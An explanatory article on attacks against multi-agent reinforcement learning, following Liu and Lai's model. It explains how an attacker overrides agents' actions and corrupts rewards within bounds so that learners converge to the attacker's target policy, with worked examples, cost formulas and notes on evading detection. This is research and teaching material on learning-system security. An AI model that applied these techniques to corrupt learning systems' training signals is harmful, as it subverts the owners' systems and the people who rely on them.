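# Attackers who override actions and corrupt rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

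## What are the agents learning, and how is their success measured?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes the current situation, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Its reward also depends on what the other agents do at the same time, and they are learning too. Researchers have used these methods to build strong players of Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) lists autonomous driving, cybersecurity and economic policy among other promising uses.

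Agents learn about their environment only through the states and rewards they receive. An attacker who can replace actions before they reach the environment and change rewards before they reach the agents may be able to decide what the agents learn. How far this works depends on what counts as a solution when several agents learn at once, and on exactly what a learning algorithm's guarantee covers.

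### One episode, step by step

The standard model of a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) uses the version with finitely many states and actions, in which play runs in episodes of a fixed length.

An episode has $H$ steps and starts in a state that the environment draws at random. At each step $h$, all $m$ agents observe the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose their actions, which together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$. The environment then draws a reward between 0 and 1 for each agent $i$, with mean $R_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a})$, and draws the next state from a probability distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. Each agent's reward and the next state therefore depend on the actions of all the agents.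 Over $K$ episodes, the agents take $T = KH$ steps.

In one of Liu and Lai's simulations, three robots collect empty cans. The state records whether each robot's battery is high or low, so there are eight states. A robot with a high battery can wait or search, and the robots that search split part of the proceeds. Each gets 0.5 on average if all three search and 0.65 if only two do. Searching may drain the battery, so a choice at one step can change the state at the next.

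The agents' rewards may be identical, which makes the agents a team, or exactly opposed, or related in any other way. With a single agent, the Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning. A Markov game with only one state and one step is the kind of game that textbooks draw as a small table.

### Policies and values

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, where $\pi_{i,h}(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ picks action $a_i$ in state $s$ at step $h$. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, while a more general policy may also depend on the history of the episode. A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty in each situation. The agents' policies together form a joint policy $\pi$. If the agents randomise independently, $\pi$ is a product policy. If they share a random signal, such as a coin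 flip they can all see, it is a correlated policy.

The value function gives the total reward that agent $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$, if everyone follows $\pi$:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{i,h'} \,\middle|\, s_h = s, \pi\right].$$

The Q-function answers a slightly different question. It gives the expected total if the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ now, whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and follow $\pi$ from the next step on:

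$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a}) = R_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{a})}\left[V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of the state that the joint action leads to. An action with a low immediate reward can still have a high Q-value if it leads to high-value states.

The agents start without knowing $R$ or $P$ and have to learn from experience. A full table of Q-values soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, because even ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by letting each agent learn separately, from its own actions and rewards.

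### A game with two agents and two actions

A very small game is enough to explain what such agents are looking for. It comes from one of Liu and Lai's proofs and has two agents, one state and one step. Both agents always receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5 each | 0.1 each |

The actions have the same names as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here an agent never gains by defecting. When the game is played twice and both agents cooperate each time, its value is 2 for each agent. If both defect in the first round and cooperate in the second, the Q-value of the joint defection is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

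A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest reward, given what the others do. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0.1 by defecting. Cooperating is the best response in both cases, so it is a dominant action, and agent 1 can choose it without guessing what agent 2 will do. Cooperating yields 0.5 more than defecting in the first case and 0.4 more in the second. The smaller margin, 0.4, will be useful below.

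A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every agent plays a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Joint cooperation is one. Joint defection is not, since either agent could raise its reward from 0.1 to 0.5 by switching. The general condition is that for every agent $i$ and every starting state $s$,

$$\max_{\pi'_i} V_{i,1}^{\pi'_i \times \pi_{-i}}(s) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon,$$

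where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. With $\epsilon = 0$ the equilibrium is exact. With a small positive $\epsilon$ it is approximate, and an agent could gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating.

The other two concepts allow the agents to coordinate. A mediator draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having heard its recommendation, gains by doing something else. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by committing to a policy of its own before hearing its recommendation. The University of Bonn's lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2018) describe the coarse kind as protecting only against unconditional deviations. The formal condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium is the inequality above, except that $\pi$ may now be correlated.

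Each set contains the one before. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so an agent learns nothing new about the others from its recommendation, and following it remains a best response. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating after seeing its recommendation. One way to deviate is to ignore the recommendation and always play the same strategy, so no agent can gain by committing to a strategy in advance either. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

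In the cooperate/defect game, the three sets coincide. If agent 1 defects with probability $p$ under some joint policy, it could gain at least $0.4p$ overall by committing to cooperate, because it would gain at least 0.4 each time it would otherwise have defected. The policy can therefore be a coarse correlated equilibrium only if $p = 0$. The same holds for agent 2, so joint cooperation is the only equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium must be close to joint cooperation, because an agent that can gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating defects with probability at most $2.5\epsilon$.

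In other games, Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise. If both go left when a coin they can both see lands heads, and right when it lands tails, they are in a correlated equilibrium, but not a Nash equilibrium, because their choices are not independent. Now suppose agent 1 can also stay out, which gives both agents 0. The mediator recommends left to both 45% of the time and right to both 45% of the time, and 10% of the time it tells agent 1 to stay out and agent 2 to go left. Each agent averages 0.9 by following the mediator, and at most 0.55 by committing to an action in advance while the other follows the mediator, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because when agent 1 is told to stay out, it knows that agent 2 is going left and would do better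 to go left too.

Learning theorists favour the larger sets because equilibria in them are easier to compute. Outside special cases such as two agents with opposed rewards, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as a whole class of problems for which nobody has an efficient algorithm. Jin and colleagues prove that agents can efficiently learn approximate correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. These are looser targets, so when a game has many coarse correlated equilibria, the proof guarantees only that the agents approach one of them and does not specify which.

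### Regret

Equilibrium describes where the agents should end up. Regret measures how well an agent has done along the way. After $K$ episodes, the best-in-hindsight regret of agent $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K,H) = \max_{\pi'_i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_{i,1}^{\pi'_i \times \pi^k_{-i}}(s_1^k) - V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}(s_1^k) \right],$$

where $\pi^k$ is the joint policy in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ is the state in which that episode starts. In words, take the single fixed policy that would have served the agent best over all the episodes, add up what it would have earned, and subtract what the agent could expect from the policies it actually used. The comparison holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. If they would have reacted to a different policy, regret does not capture that.

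In the running example, suppose that agent 2 always cooperates and that agent 1, while still learning, defects 2,000 times in a million rounds. Each defection lowers its reward by 0.5, so its regret is 1,000, or 0.001 per step. Whether that is good depends on how regret grows from there. If agent 1 keeps defecting once every 500 rounds, its regret grows linearly, reaching 100,000 after a hundred million rounds. The average stays at 0.001, so the agent has stopped improving. If regret instead grows like the square root of the number of steps, it is only 10,000 by then, and the average has fallen to 0.0001. This growth is sublinear, which researchers write as $o(T)$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and it means that the average regret per step goes to zero. Learning with sublinear regret is usually called "no-regret learning", which is somewhat misleading because total regret may keep rising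 forever.

Foster and colleagues restate a standard result linking regret to equilibrium. If every agent's regret over $K$ episodes is at most $\epsilon K$, then a mediator who picks one of those episodes at random and has everyone replay its policies produces an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The converse is also true. Both directions hold because an agent's regret divided by $K$ is exactly what it could have gained per episode by committing in advance to one policy.

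Low regret also limits how often an agent can play a dominated action. In the running example, defecting yields at least 0.4 less reward than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. An agent with a regret of 1,000 therefore defects at most 2,500 times on average, however many rounds it plays.

### Guarantees that hold for any game

The designer of a learning algorithm does not know which game it will be used on, so theorists prove guarantees for whole classes of games. Some efficient algorithms for one-step games have regret that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, even if the other players act adversarially. For Markov games with finitely many states and actions, Jin and colleagues bound the number of episodes that V-learning, their decentralised algorithm, needs to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound depends on the length of an episode,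 the number of states, the largest number of actions any agent has, and the desired accuracy, but not on what the rewards are for. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) gives a similar bound for games in which an agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions.

An attacker can exploit this generality. Suppose the rewards that reach the two agents in the running example are altered so that joint defection appears to give 1 and joint cooperation 0.1. The altered game belongs to the same class, so the guarantee covers it too. Defecting is now dominant, and a better algorithm settles on this wrong behaviour faster. An agent with a regret of 1,000, measured in the altered game, can have cooperated at most 2,500 times.

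Several of Liu and Lai's theorems assume that each agent's regret has a sublinear bound in any Markov game when no attacker is present. This assumption is safe for one-step games but much stronger than it looks for longer ones. Foster and colleagues prove that, if PPAD problems are as hard as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm gives every agent sublinear regret in general Markov games, even when there are only three agents and the game is fully known. If the agents must learn the game by playing it, they may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

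Those results measure regret against policies that may use the whole history of an episode. Liu and Lai define policies as Markov, which gives a weaker benchmark. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) obtains sublinear regret against that benchmark, provided that all agents run the same algorithm. Results against arbitrary opponents are less favorable. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) obtains regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ in some cases where the opponents reveal their policies after each episode, and proves a hardness result for the case where they do not.

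Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, also handled history-dependent deviations, again with all agents running the same algorithm. Their bound on the error after $K$ episodes of $H$ steps shrinks like $K^{-3/(3H+1)}$, so the average regret goes to zero, but very slowly. With ten steps per episode, halving the bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

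V-learning's guarantee applies to a policy that the agents assemble after training by sampling from their past policies with a shared random seed. Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that the algorithm has no regret guarantee for the learning phase, which is when an attacker on the channel would act.

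## What can the attacker see, change and want?

Agents that learn while they play send actions to the environment and receive states and rewards through a channel. In Liu and Lai's 2023 model, the attacker reads everything that passes through this channel and alters some of it. The channel may be a radio link to a robot or a data pipeline. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, point out that large recommendation systems select actions, collect rewards and update policies in separate modules. An attacker can interfere when such a system matches rewards to actions or when it passes on the matched pairs.

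### One step under attack

The attacker sees the state, every agent's action and every reward. Each step of an episode runs as follows:

1. The agents observe the state $s$, and each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, its chosen action.
2. The attacker may replace any agent's chosen action with another action from that agent's own set. This is an action override. The environment receives the executed joint action $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$, which equals $\mathbf{a}$ if the attacker has left everything alone.
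3. The environment draws a reward $r_i$ for each agent, with mean $R_{i,h}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$, and draws the next state from $P_h(\cdot \mid s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$.
4. The attacker may replace any reward $r_i$ with a different number $\tilde{r}_i$. This is reward corruption.
5. Each agent receives $\tilde{r}_i$ and the next state. Unaware of the attacker, it credits both to the action it chose.

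An attack that uses both powers is a mixed attack.

Overriding an agent's action can change both the rewards and the next state, but the attacker cannot set either directly. It can only choose among the agent's available actions, and the environment then draws the outcome at random. Corrupting rewards lets the attacker set an agent's reward exactly but not control the state. It also affects one agent at a time, whereas an override can change other agents' rewards too. Suppose both agents in the cooperate/defect game choose to cooperate and the attacker makes agent 1 defect. Agent 2's reward also falls from 1 to 0.5, although the attacker did not change its action.

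In Liu and Lai's protocol, the attacker cannot falsify the state, so the agents always receive the true next state. Liu and Lai do write that the attacker can "override actions and observations of agents", but "observations" probably refers to the rewards. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) uses "observation poisoning" for tampering with either the reward signal or the state signal.

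*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things an attacker might change: the state itself, what the victim observes of it, the action, and the reward. The attacker in the multi-agent model can change only the last two. Overriding actions can still do great damage. In one of the paper's examples, a victim crosses a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can tamper only in two unguarded regions. The victim collects a total reward of 3 without an attack, 0 if the attacker can move it directly, −100 if the attacker falsifies what it sees, and −160 if the attacker overrides its actions. This victim follows a fixed policy, so the figures measure harm to an agent that has finished learning.

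### Cost and loss

Liu and Lai judge an attack by how much the attacker interferes and by how far the agents remain from what it wants. The attack cost over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with $m$ agents is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(K,H) = \sum_{k,h,i} \mathbb{1}\left(\tilde{a}_{i,h}^k \neq a_{i,h}^k\right) + \sum_{k,h,i} \left|r_{i,h}^k - \tilde{r}_{i,h}^k\right|,$$

where the sums run over all episodes, steps and agents, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the number of overridden actions plus the total size of the reward changes.

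What counts as loss depends on the attacker's goal. It may want the agents to learn a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which names one action for each agent in each state and step. The attack loss is then the number of times an agent chooses something else:

$$\mathrm{Loss1}(K,H) = \sum_{k,h,i} \mathbb{1}\left(a_{i,h}^k \neq \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s_h^k)\right).$$

This formula uses the action the agents choose, $a$, not the executed action, $\tilde{a}$. Even if an attacker overrode every action it didn't want, its loss would not fall until the agents themselves chose differently.

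Alternatively, the attacker may have a reward function of its own, $R_\dagger$, which assigns a number to each state and joint action. Its loss is then the reward it forgoes because the agents follow their policies $\pi^k$ instead of the joint policy $\pi^*$ that would suit it best:

$$\mathrm{Loss2}(K,H) = \sum_{k} V^{\pi^*}_{\dagger,1}(s^k_1) - \sum_{k} V^{\pi^k}_{\dagger,1}(s^k_1).$$

Here $V_\dagger$ is the value function from the previous section, with the attacker's rewards in place of an agent's. If the target policy is $\pi^*$, Loss2 is at most $H$ times Loss1, because the attacker's total reward in an episode is at most $H$ and each departure from $\pi^*$ can lower that reward in only one episode.

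A short trace shows the bookkeeping for two agents playing five rounds of the cooperate/defect game. Each agent receives a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.1 if both defect, and 0.5 otherwise. For simplicity, rewards are fixed at their means. The attacker wants both agents to defect, but its interventions here are arbitrary. Action pairs list agent 1 first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

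| Round | Chosen | Executed | Rewards issued | Rewards received | Cost | Loss1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | C, D | D, D | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | D, C | D, C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | C, C | D, D | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | D, D | D, D | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **5.9** | **6** |

The cost consists of three overrides and 2.9 in reward changes. The loss is 6 out of a possible 10. The loss in round 4 is 2 because both agents had chosen to cooperate, even though the environment receives the joint action the attacker wants.

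Now suppose the attacker wants to keep agent 1's reward low, so its own reward is 1 minus agent 1's. It gets 0.9 from joint defection, 0.5 from mixed choices and 0 from joint cooperation. If the agents' policies in each round put all their weight on the actions they chose, the attacker forgoes 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0, so Loss2 is 2.6, which again includes the full loss from round 4.

Five rounds are too few to show whether an attack works, because the definitions depend on how loss and cost grow with the number of steps $T$. An attack is successful if its loss is sublinear in $T$, so that the share of steps on which agents depart from the target policy goes to zero. It is also efficient if its cost is sublinear. Both conditions are necessary. An attacker who does nothing has zero cost, but agents in the cooperate/defect game will learn to cooperate, and the attacker's loss will grow without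 slowing down.

Neither definition requires the attacker to minimise the attack's cost. Liu and Lai want to minimise cost and loss together, or one of them under a limit on the other, but they consider the exact optimum too hard to find and aim for sublinear growth in both instead. McMahan and colleagues compute optimal attacks against victims whose policies stay fixed, in many cases efficiently.

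### What the cost leaves out

An override counts as 1, the same as the largest possible change to a reward between 0 and 1. This weighting is a convention. Liu and Lai's 2021 paper gives the example of an attacker who alters the braking force of a self-driving car. This may be much harder than editing a number in a log, and much more harmful, but it still counts as 1.

The weight given to an override relative to a unit of reward change doesn't affect whether an attack is efficient. Even if each override counted as 50, the total would be sublinear exactly when the number of overrides and the sum of reward changes both are. The weight does matter when comparing attacks over a fixed period. If each override counts as 1, an attack with 1,000 overrides has a lower total than one with reward changes of 1,500, but if each counts as 2, it has a higher total.

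The reward term also doesn't measure how often the attacker intervenes. An attacker could change one agent's reward at every step, by $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. After a million steps the changes would add up to only about 2,000. The total grows like the square root of $T$, so it is sublinear even though the attacker intervenes at every step. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore records the number of corrupted rewards separately from the total amount. A third quantity is the largest single change, which may be what a simple alarm would catch. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack with an earlier one by Xu and Singh, whose definition of efficiency includes a cap on the largest single change.

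This way of counting leaves out the attacker's access to the channel. Even an attacker that rarely intervenes has to be present at every step, because it cannot know in advance when an agent will depart from the target policy. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, call such permanent control unrealistic. On a restaurant app, for example, an attacker can register fake accounts but cannot keep rewriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. The objection is strongest when feedback comes from many independent people, and weaker when all of it passes through one link that an attacker has already taken over.

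Some changes may be impossible, or too conspicuous to ever be worth making. McMahan and colleagues handle this by restricting the attacker to a set of permitted replacements, which can depend on what has happened so far in the step. In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker may replace the agent's action with any other it has, in any state.

### Goals and knowledge

An attacker can often express the same goal as either a target policy or a reward function. To hurt agent $i$, the attacker can set $R_\dagger = 1 - R_i$ or pick a target policy that is bad for that agent. To favour a group, the attacker can use the group's average reward, which stays between 0 and 1. In the simulation with three can-collecting robots, Liu and Lai test one attacker who tries to maximise robot 1's rewards and another who tries to minimise the rewards of robots 2 and 3. McMahan and colleagues also express the goal of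 a target policy as a reward function, which gives the attacker a reward of 1 whenever the victim chooses the target action.

The target policy must be deterministic, and its joint action must give every agent a positive mean reward in every state. The attacker is not allowed to push a reward below 0, so if an agent earned nothing by following the target policy, the attacker could not make any alternative look worse.

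The two goals come apart when the attacker lacks information. Liu and Lai distinguish three attackers:

| Attacker | Knows the game | Knows its target policy | Loss that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes, or works it out from its reward function | Loss1 or Loss2 |
| Gray-box | No | Yes | Loss1, and Loss2 if it has a reward function |
| Black-box | No | No, it has only a reward function | Loss2 |

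An attacker knows the game if it knows the mean reward and the transition probabilities for every state and joint action. It can then calculate its best joint policy backwards from the last step of an episode, so it can start from either a reward function that describes its goal or a target policy. A gray-box attacker knows what it wants the agents to do but nothing about how the environment will respond. A black-box attacker also does not know which behaviour would serve it best, and has to find out by experiment while the agents are learning. Neither the gray-box nor the black-box attacker needs to know which algorithms the agents run.

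Unlike the other attackers, a black-box attacker needs a sample of its own reward after each step, which it uses to estimate the rest of its reward function. If it aims to increase robot 1's reward, it can read this sample from the channel, which already carries robot 1's reward. If the agents' rewards do not reflect its aim, it would need its own way to measure progress.

Other papers use these labels differently. In their 2021 paper, Liu and Lai use "black-box" for an attacker who has a target policy but does not know the environment or the agent's algorithm. The table calls this attacker gray-box. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give their black-box attacker a target policy. A claim that a black-box attack succeeds can therefore be weaker than a reader using the table's definition would expect.

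### Why the altered rewards stay between 0 and 1

The environment's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the main results assume the attacker's corrupted rewards do too. Without this restriction, the attacker could always succeed by corrupting rewards alone. It could replace the reward for any non-target action with $-H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. In a ten-step episode, an agent that departed from the target policy once would receive −10 for that step and at most 9 from the other nine, so its total would be negative. An agent that always followed the target policy would total at least zero, so any competent learner would soon stop departing from it.

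Liu and Lai don't allow the attacker to push rewards outside their usual range, because that would be easy to detect. Zeng and colleagues point out that a real site collecting clicks or ratings from one to five stars would filter out any other value or flag it as suspicious. The restriction also keeps the altered game within the class of games that the learning guarantees cover.

Papers differ in how strictly they apply this restriction. Liu and Lai apply it to the mean reward after the attack, so an attacker could in principle deliver 2 half the time and 0 the other half. However, the attacks they build without knowledge of the game replace rewards only with 0 or 1. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) confines every individual reward to the range, which fits the argument about detection better. That paper studies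 single agents and shows that an attacker who only corrupts rewards can install any target policy when rewards are unbounded, but cannot do so for some environments and target policies when they are bounded.

A reward within the allowed range can still be unusual. The zeros in round 1 of the trace are within the range, but every joint action in that game has a mean reward of at least 0.1. An agent would have to know the payoffs beforehand to recognize the zeros as unusual.

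### Where the model comes from

Each part of the cost formula comes from earlier work on bandits, which are learning problems with a single state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Jun and colleagues studied an attacker who could change each reward before the learner saw it, and measured the cost as the sum of the absolute changes. They called an attack successful if the learner picked the attacker's chosen arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds. Against two standard algorithms, the cost grew only like the logarithm of the number of rounds, which doubles between a million rounds and a trillion.

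This attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the one it wants the learner to choose. It could instead raise that arm's reward, but a successful attack makes the learner choose that arm in almost every round. The attacker would then have to alter the reward each time, and the total change would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studied an attacker that could swap the learner's arm for another before the environment responded, but could not change the reward. It therefore measured the attack by the number of rounds in which the attacker intervened, rather than by the total change in reward. A logarithmic number of interventions was again enough, provided that the arm the attacker wanted the learner to choose was not the worst one. If it was, any arm swapped in had an average reward at least as high,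 so the attacker could not make the other arms look worse.

In a 2021 paper, Liu and Lai extended action overrides to reinforcement learning with many states, where a swapped action also changes what happens next. Their cost and loss are the formulas above for one agent, without the reward term. A year later, Rangi and colleagues combined overrides with reward corruption in what they called a man-in-the-middle attack, after the computer security term for someone who secretly relays and alters messages between two parties. They added the number of overrides to the total reward change, as in the multi-agent formula. In one of their examples, a fleet of drones learns where to patrol for poachers, while the poachers falsify the drones' feedback and alter their movements.

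Liu and Lai's 2023 model keeps this attacker and extends the sums to several agents. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on attacks that corrupt human preference data, lists the model in its literature review as an extension beyond single-agent learning. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues still measure attacks the older way, adding up absolute reward changes and requiring the learner to follow the target policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes.

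McMahan and colleagues show that when the victims' policies are fixed, the attacker can treat them as a single victim that chooses a joint action. But agents that are still learning each compare only their own actions, given what the others are doing, so the attacker has to make the target action attractive to every agent separately. Any override it uses to influence one agent can also change the others' rewards.

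## What do the agents know, and what do they mistake?

An attacker can make a bad action look attractive only if the agents trust the rewards and states they receive. In Liu and Lai's multi-agent model, no agent knows what the attacker has changed, or even that an attacker exists. Each agent therefore takes its reward as genuine, and attributes that reward and the next state to the joint action the agents chose, even if the environment received a different one. Liu and Lai's 2021 single-agent paper also assumes that the agent is unaware of the attacker and its changes.

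The agents are learning algorithms, so what they "know" is the data they receive and the assumptions built into their update rules. Standard update rules don't account for a difference between the action chosen and the action executed, so most off-the-shelf algorithms fit the assumption that agents don't know their actions may be overridden. If a human operator suspects an attack but keeps running the same algorithm on the same data, the agents will learn the same policies.

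### A true record with a false meaning

Many learners record each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If a learner chooses action A and the attacker makes the environment execute B, the record contains A, the reward for B, and the state that B led to. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, point out that an attacker could produce the same record by letting the learner choose and execute B, then changing B to A in the learner's records. They set this second method aside because a learner can trivially defend against it, presumably by keeping its own note of what it chose. Such a note doesn't help against an override, because the learner did choose A and is mistaken only in thinking that A produced the outcome.

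The formula that Rangi and colleagues use for a single learner's observed reward contains the same mismatch:

$$r^{o}(s, a) = r(s, \tilde{a}) + \epsilon(s, a).$$

The left side is the reward the learner records for its chosen action $a$. The right side is the environment's reward for the executed action $\tilde{a}$, plus the attacker's change, which can be positive or negative.

### The post-attack game

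If the attacker follows a fixed rule, these errors add up to something orderly. Suppose its interventions depend only on the current state, the step and the actions, possibly with some randomness. Let $A_h(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ be the probability that the environment receives $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ when the agents choose $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ at step $h$. From the agents' side, the probability of moving to state $s'$ is then

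$$\tilde{P}_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{a}}} A_h(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \, P_h(s' \mid s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}).$$

This is an average of the true transition probabilities, weighted by the chance of each override. If the attacker never intervenes after $\mathbf{a}$, all the weight is on $\mathbf{a}$ and $\tilde{P}_h$ equals $P_h$.

Liu and Lai state this formula for transitions in general, and work out the rewards for each of their attacks. The general reward formula follows from the same averaging. Let $\rho_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$ be the mean reward that agent $i$ receives when the agents choose $\mathbf{a}$ and the environment executes $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$. Then

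$$\tilde{R}_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{a}}} A_h(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \, \rho_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}).$$

If the attacker does not corrupt rewards, $\rho_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$ is the true mean reward for the executed action, $R_{i,h}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$. If it does, $\rho$ can be any number between 0 and 1.

Together, $\tilde{P}$ and $\tilde{R}$ define the post-attack game, a Markov game with the same states, actions and episode length as the real game. The agents' value functions and equilibria in it are defined as usual, with $\tilde{P}$ and $\tilde{R}$ in place of $P$ and $R$.

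The can-collecting robots illustrate what agents observe in such a game. Suppose it is daytime, all three batteries are high, robot 1 chooses to wait, and robots 2 and 3 choose to search. Without an attack, robot 1 gets an average reward of 0.4, and the other two get 0.65 each. Suppose the attacker now changes robot 1's "wait" to "search" half the time. When all three search, each gets 0.5, so robot 1 will find that waiting yields an average of 0.45. Searching by day drains a high battery with probability 0.3, so if waiting never drains it, robot 1 will also find that its battery drains 15% of the times it chooses to wait. Robots 2 and 3 will find that searching while robot 1 waits yields an average of 0.575, although the attacker never tampered with their actions or rewards.

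All this depends on the attacker following a fixed rule. If the attacker changes its behaviour over time, the agents face a changing environment instead of a single post-attack game. Liu and Lai's black-box attacker changes its behaviour because it has to explore before it knows what to teach the agents, and they accept that agents might notice the change.

### The right forecast for the wrong reason

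In a game with one agent, one state and one step, suppose that action A pays 0.8 on average and B pays 0.3. When the learner chooses A, the attacker replaces it with B three times in four. The learner's estimate for A converges to

$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.425.$$

If every reward is either 0 or 1, the rewards that follow A are distributed like tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability 42.5%, so no amount of data would reveal that they come from two different actions.

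As long as the attacker stays and keeps to its rule, 0.425 is the correct average reward for choosing A, but it is a bad estimate of what the action itself is worth. The learner still prefers A, since an average of 0.8 and 0.3 cannot fall below 0.3.

Reward corruption also makes the forecast inaccurate. Suppose the attacker also delivers a reward of 0 each time it overrides A. The learner then receives an average of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 when it chooses A, while the environment still issues an average of 0.425.

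| Mean reward | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attacker | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Issued by the environment under either attack | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| Received, with overrides only | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| Received, with overrides and zeros | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The bottom row shows the post-attack game for the mixed attack, in which B is the better action. A good learning algorithm will discover this quickly. Suppose it plays a million rounds with a regret of 1,000, measured in the post-attack game. Each choice of A adds 0.1 to that regret, so the algorithm has chosen A 10,000 times and B 990,000 times, which is nearly optimal by the rewards it observes.

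The learner has done badly when measured by the rewards that the environment issues. If it had always chosen A, the environment would have issued about 124,000 more in total reward, even with the attacker overriding three choices in four. Without an attacker, always choosing A would have earned about 499,000 more. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, but it covers the bottom row of the table, and the learner's owner cares about the top row.

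In their proofs, Liu and Lai replace every value function in the definition of regret with its post-attack counterpart, then use the algorithm's regret bound to limit how often agents depart from the target policy. Agents with low regret in the post-attack game approach a coarse correlated equilibrium of that game, which need not be an equilibrium of the real one. If an attack leads both agents in the cooperate/defect game to defect, neither has any reason to think that switching would increase its reward.

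In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), the agent learns offline from a model of the environment whose rewards an attacker has already altered. An undefended agent optimises its score under the altered rewards and does not know the true ones.

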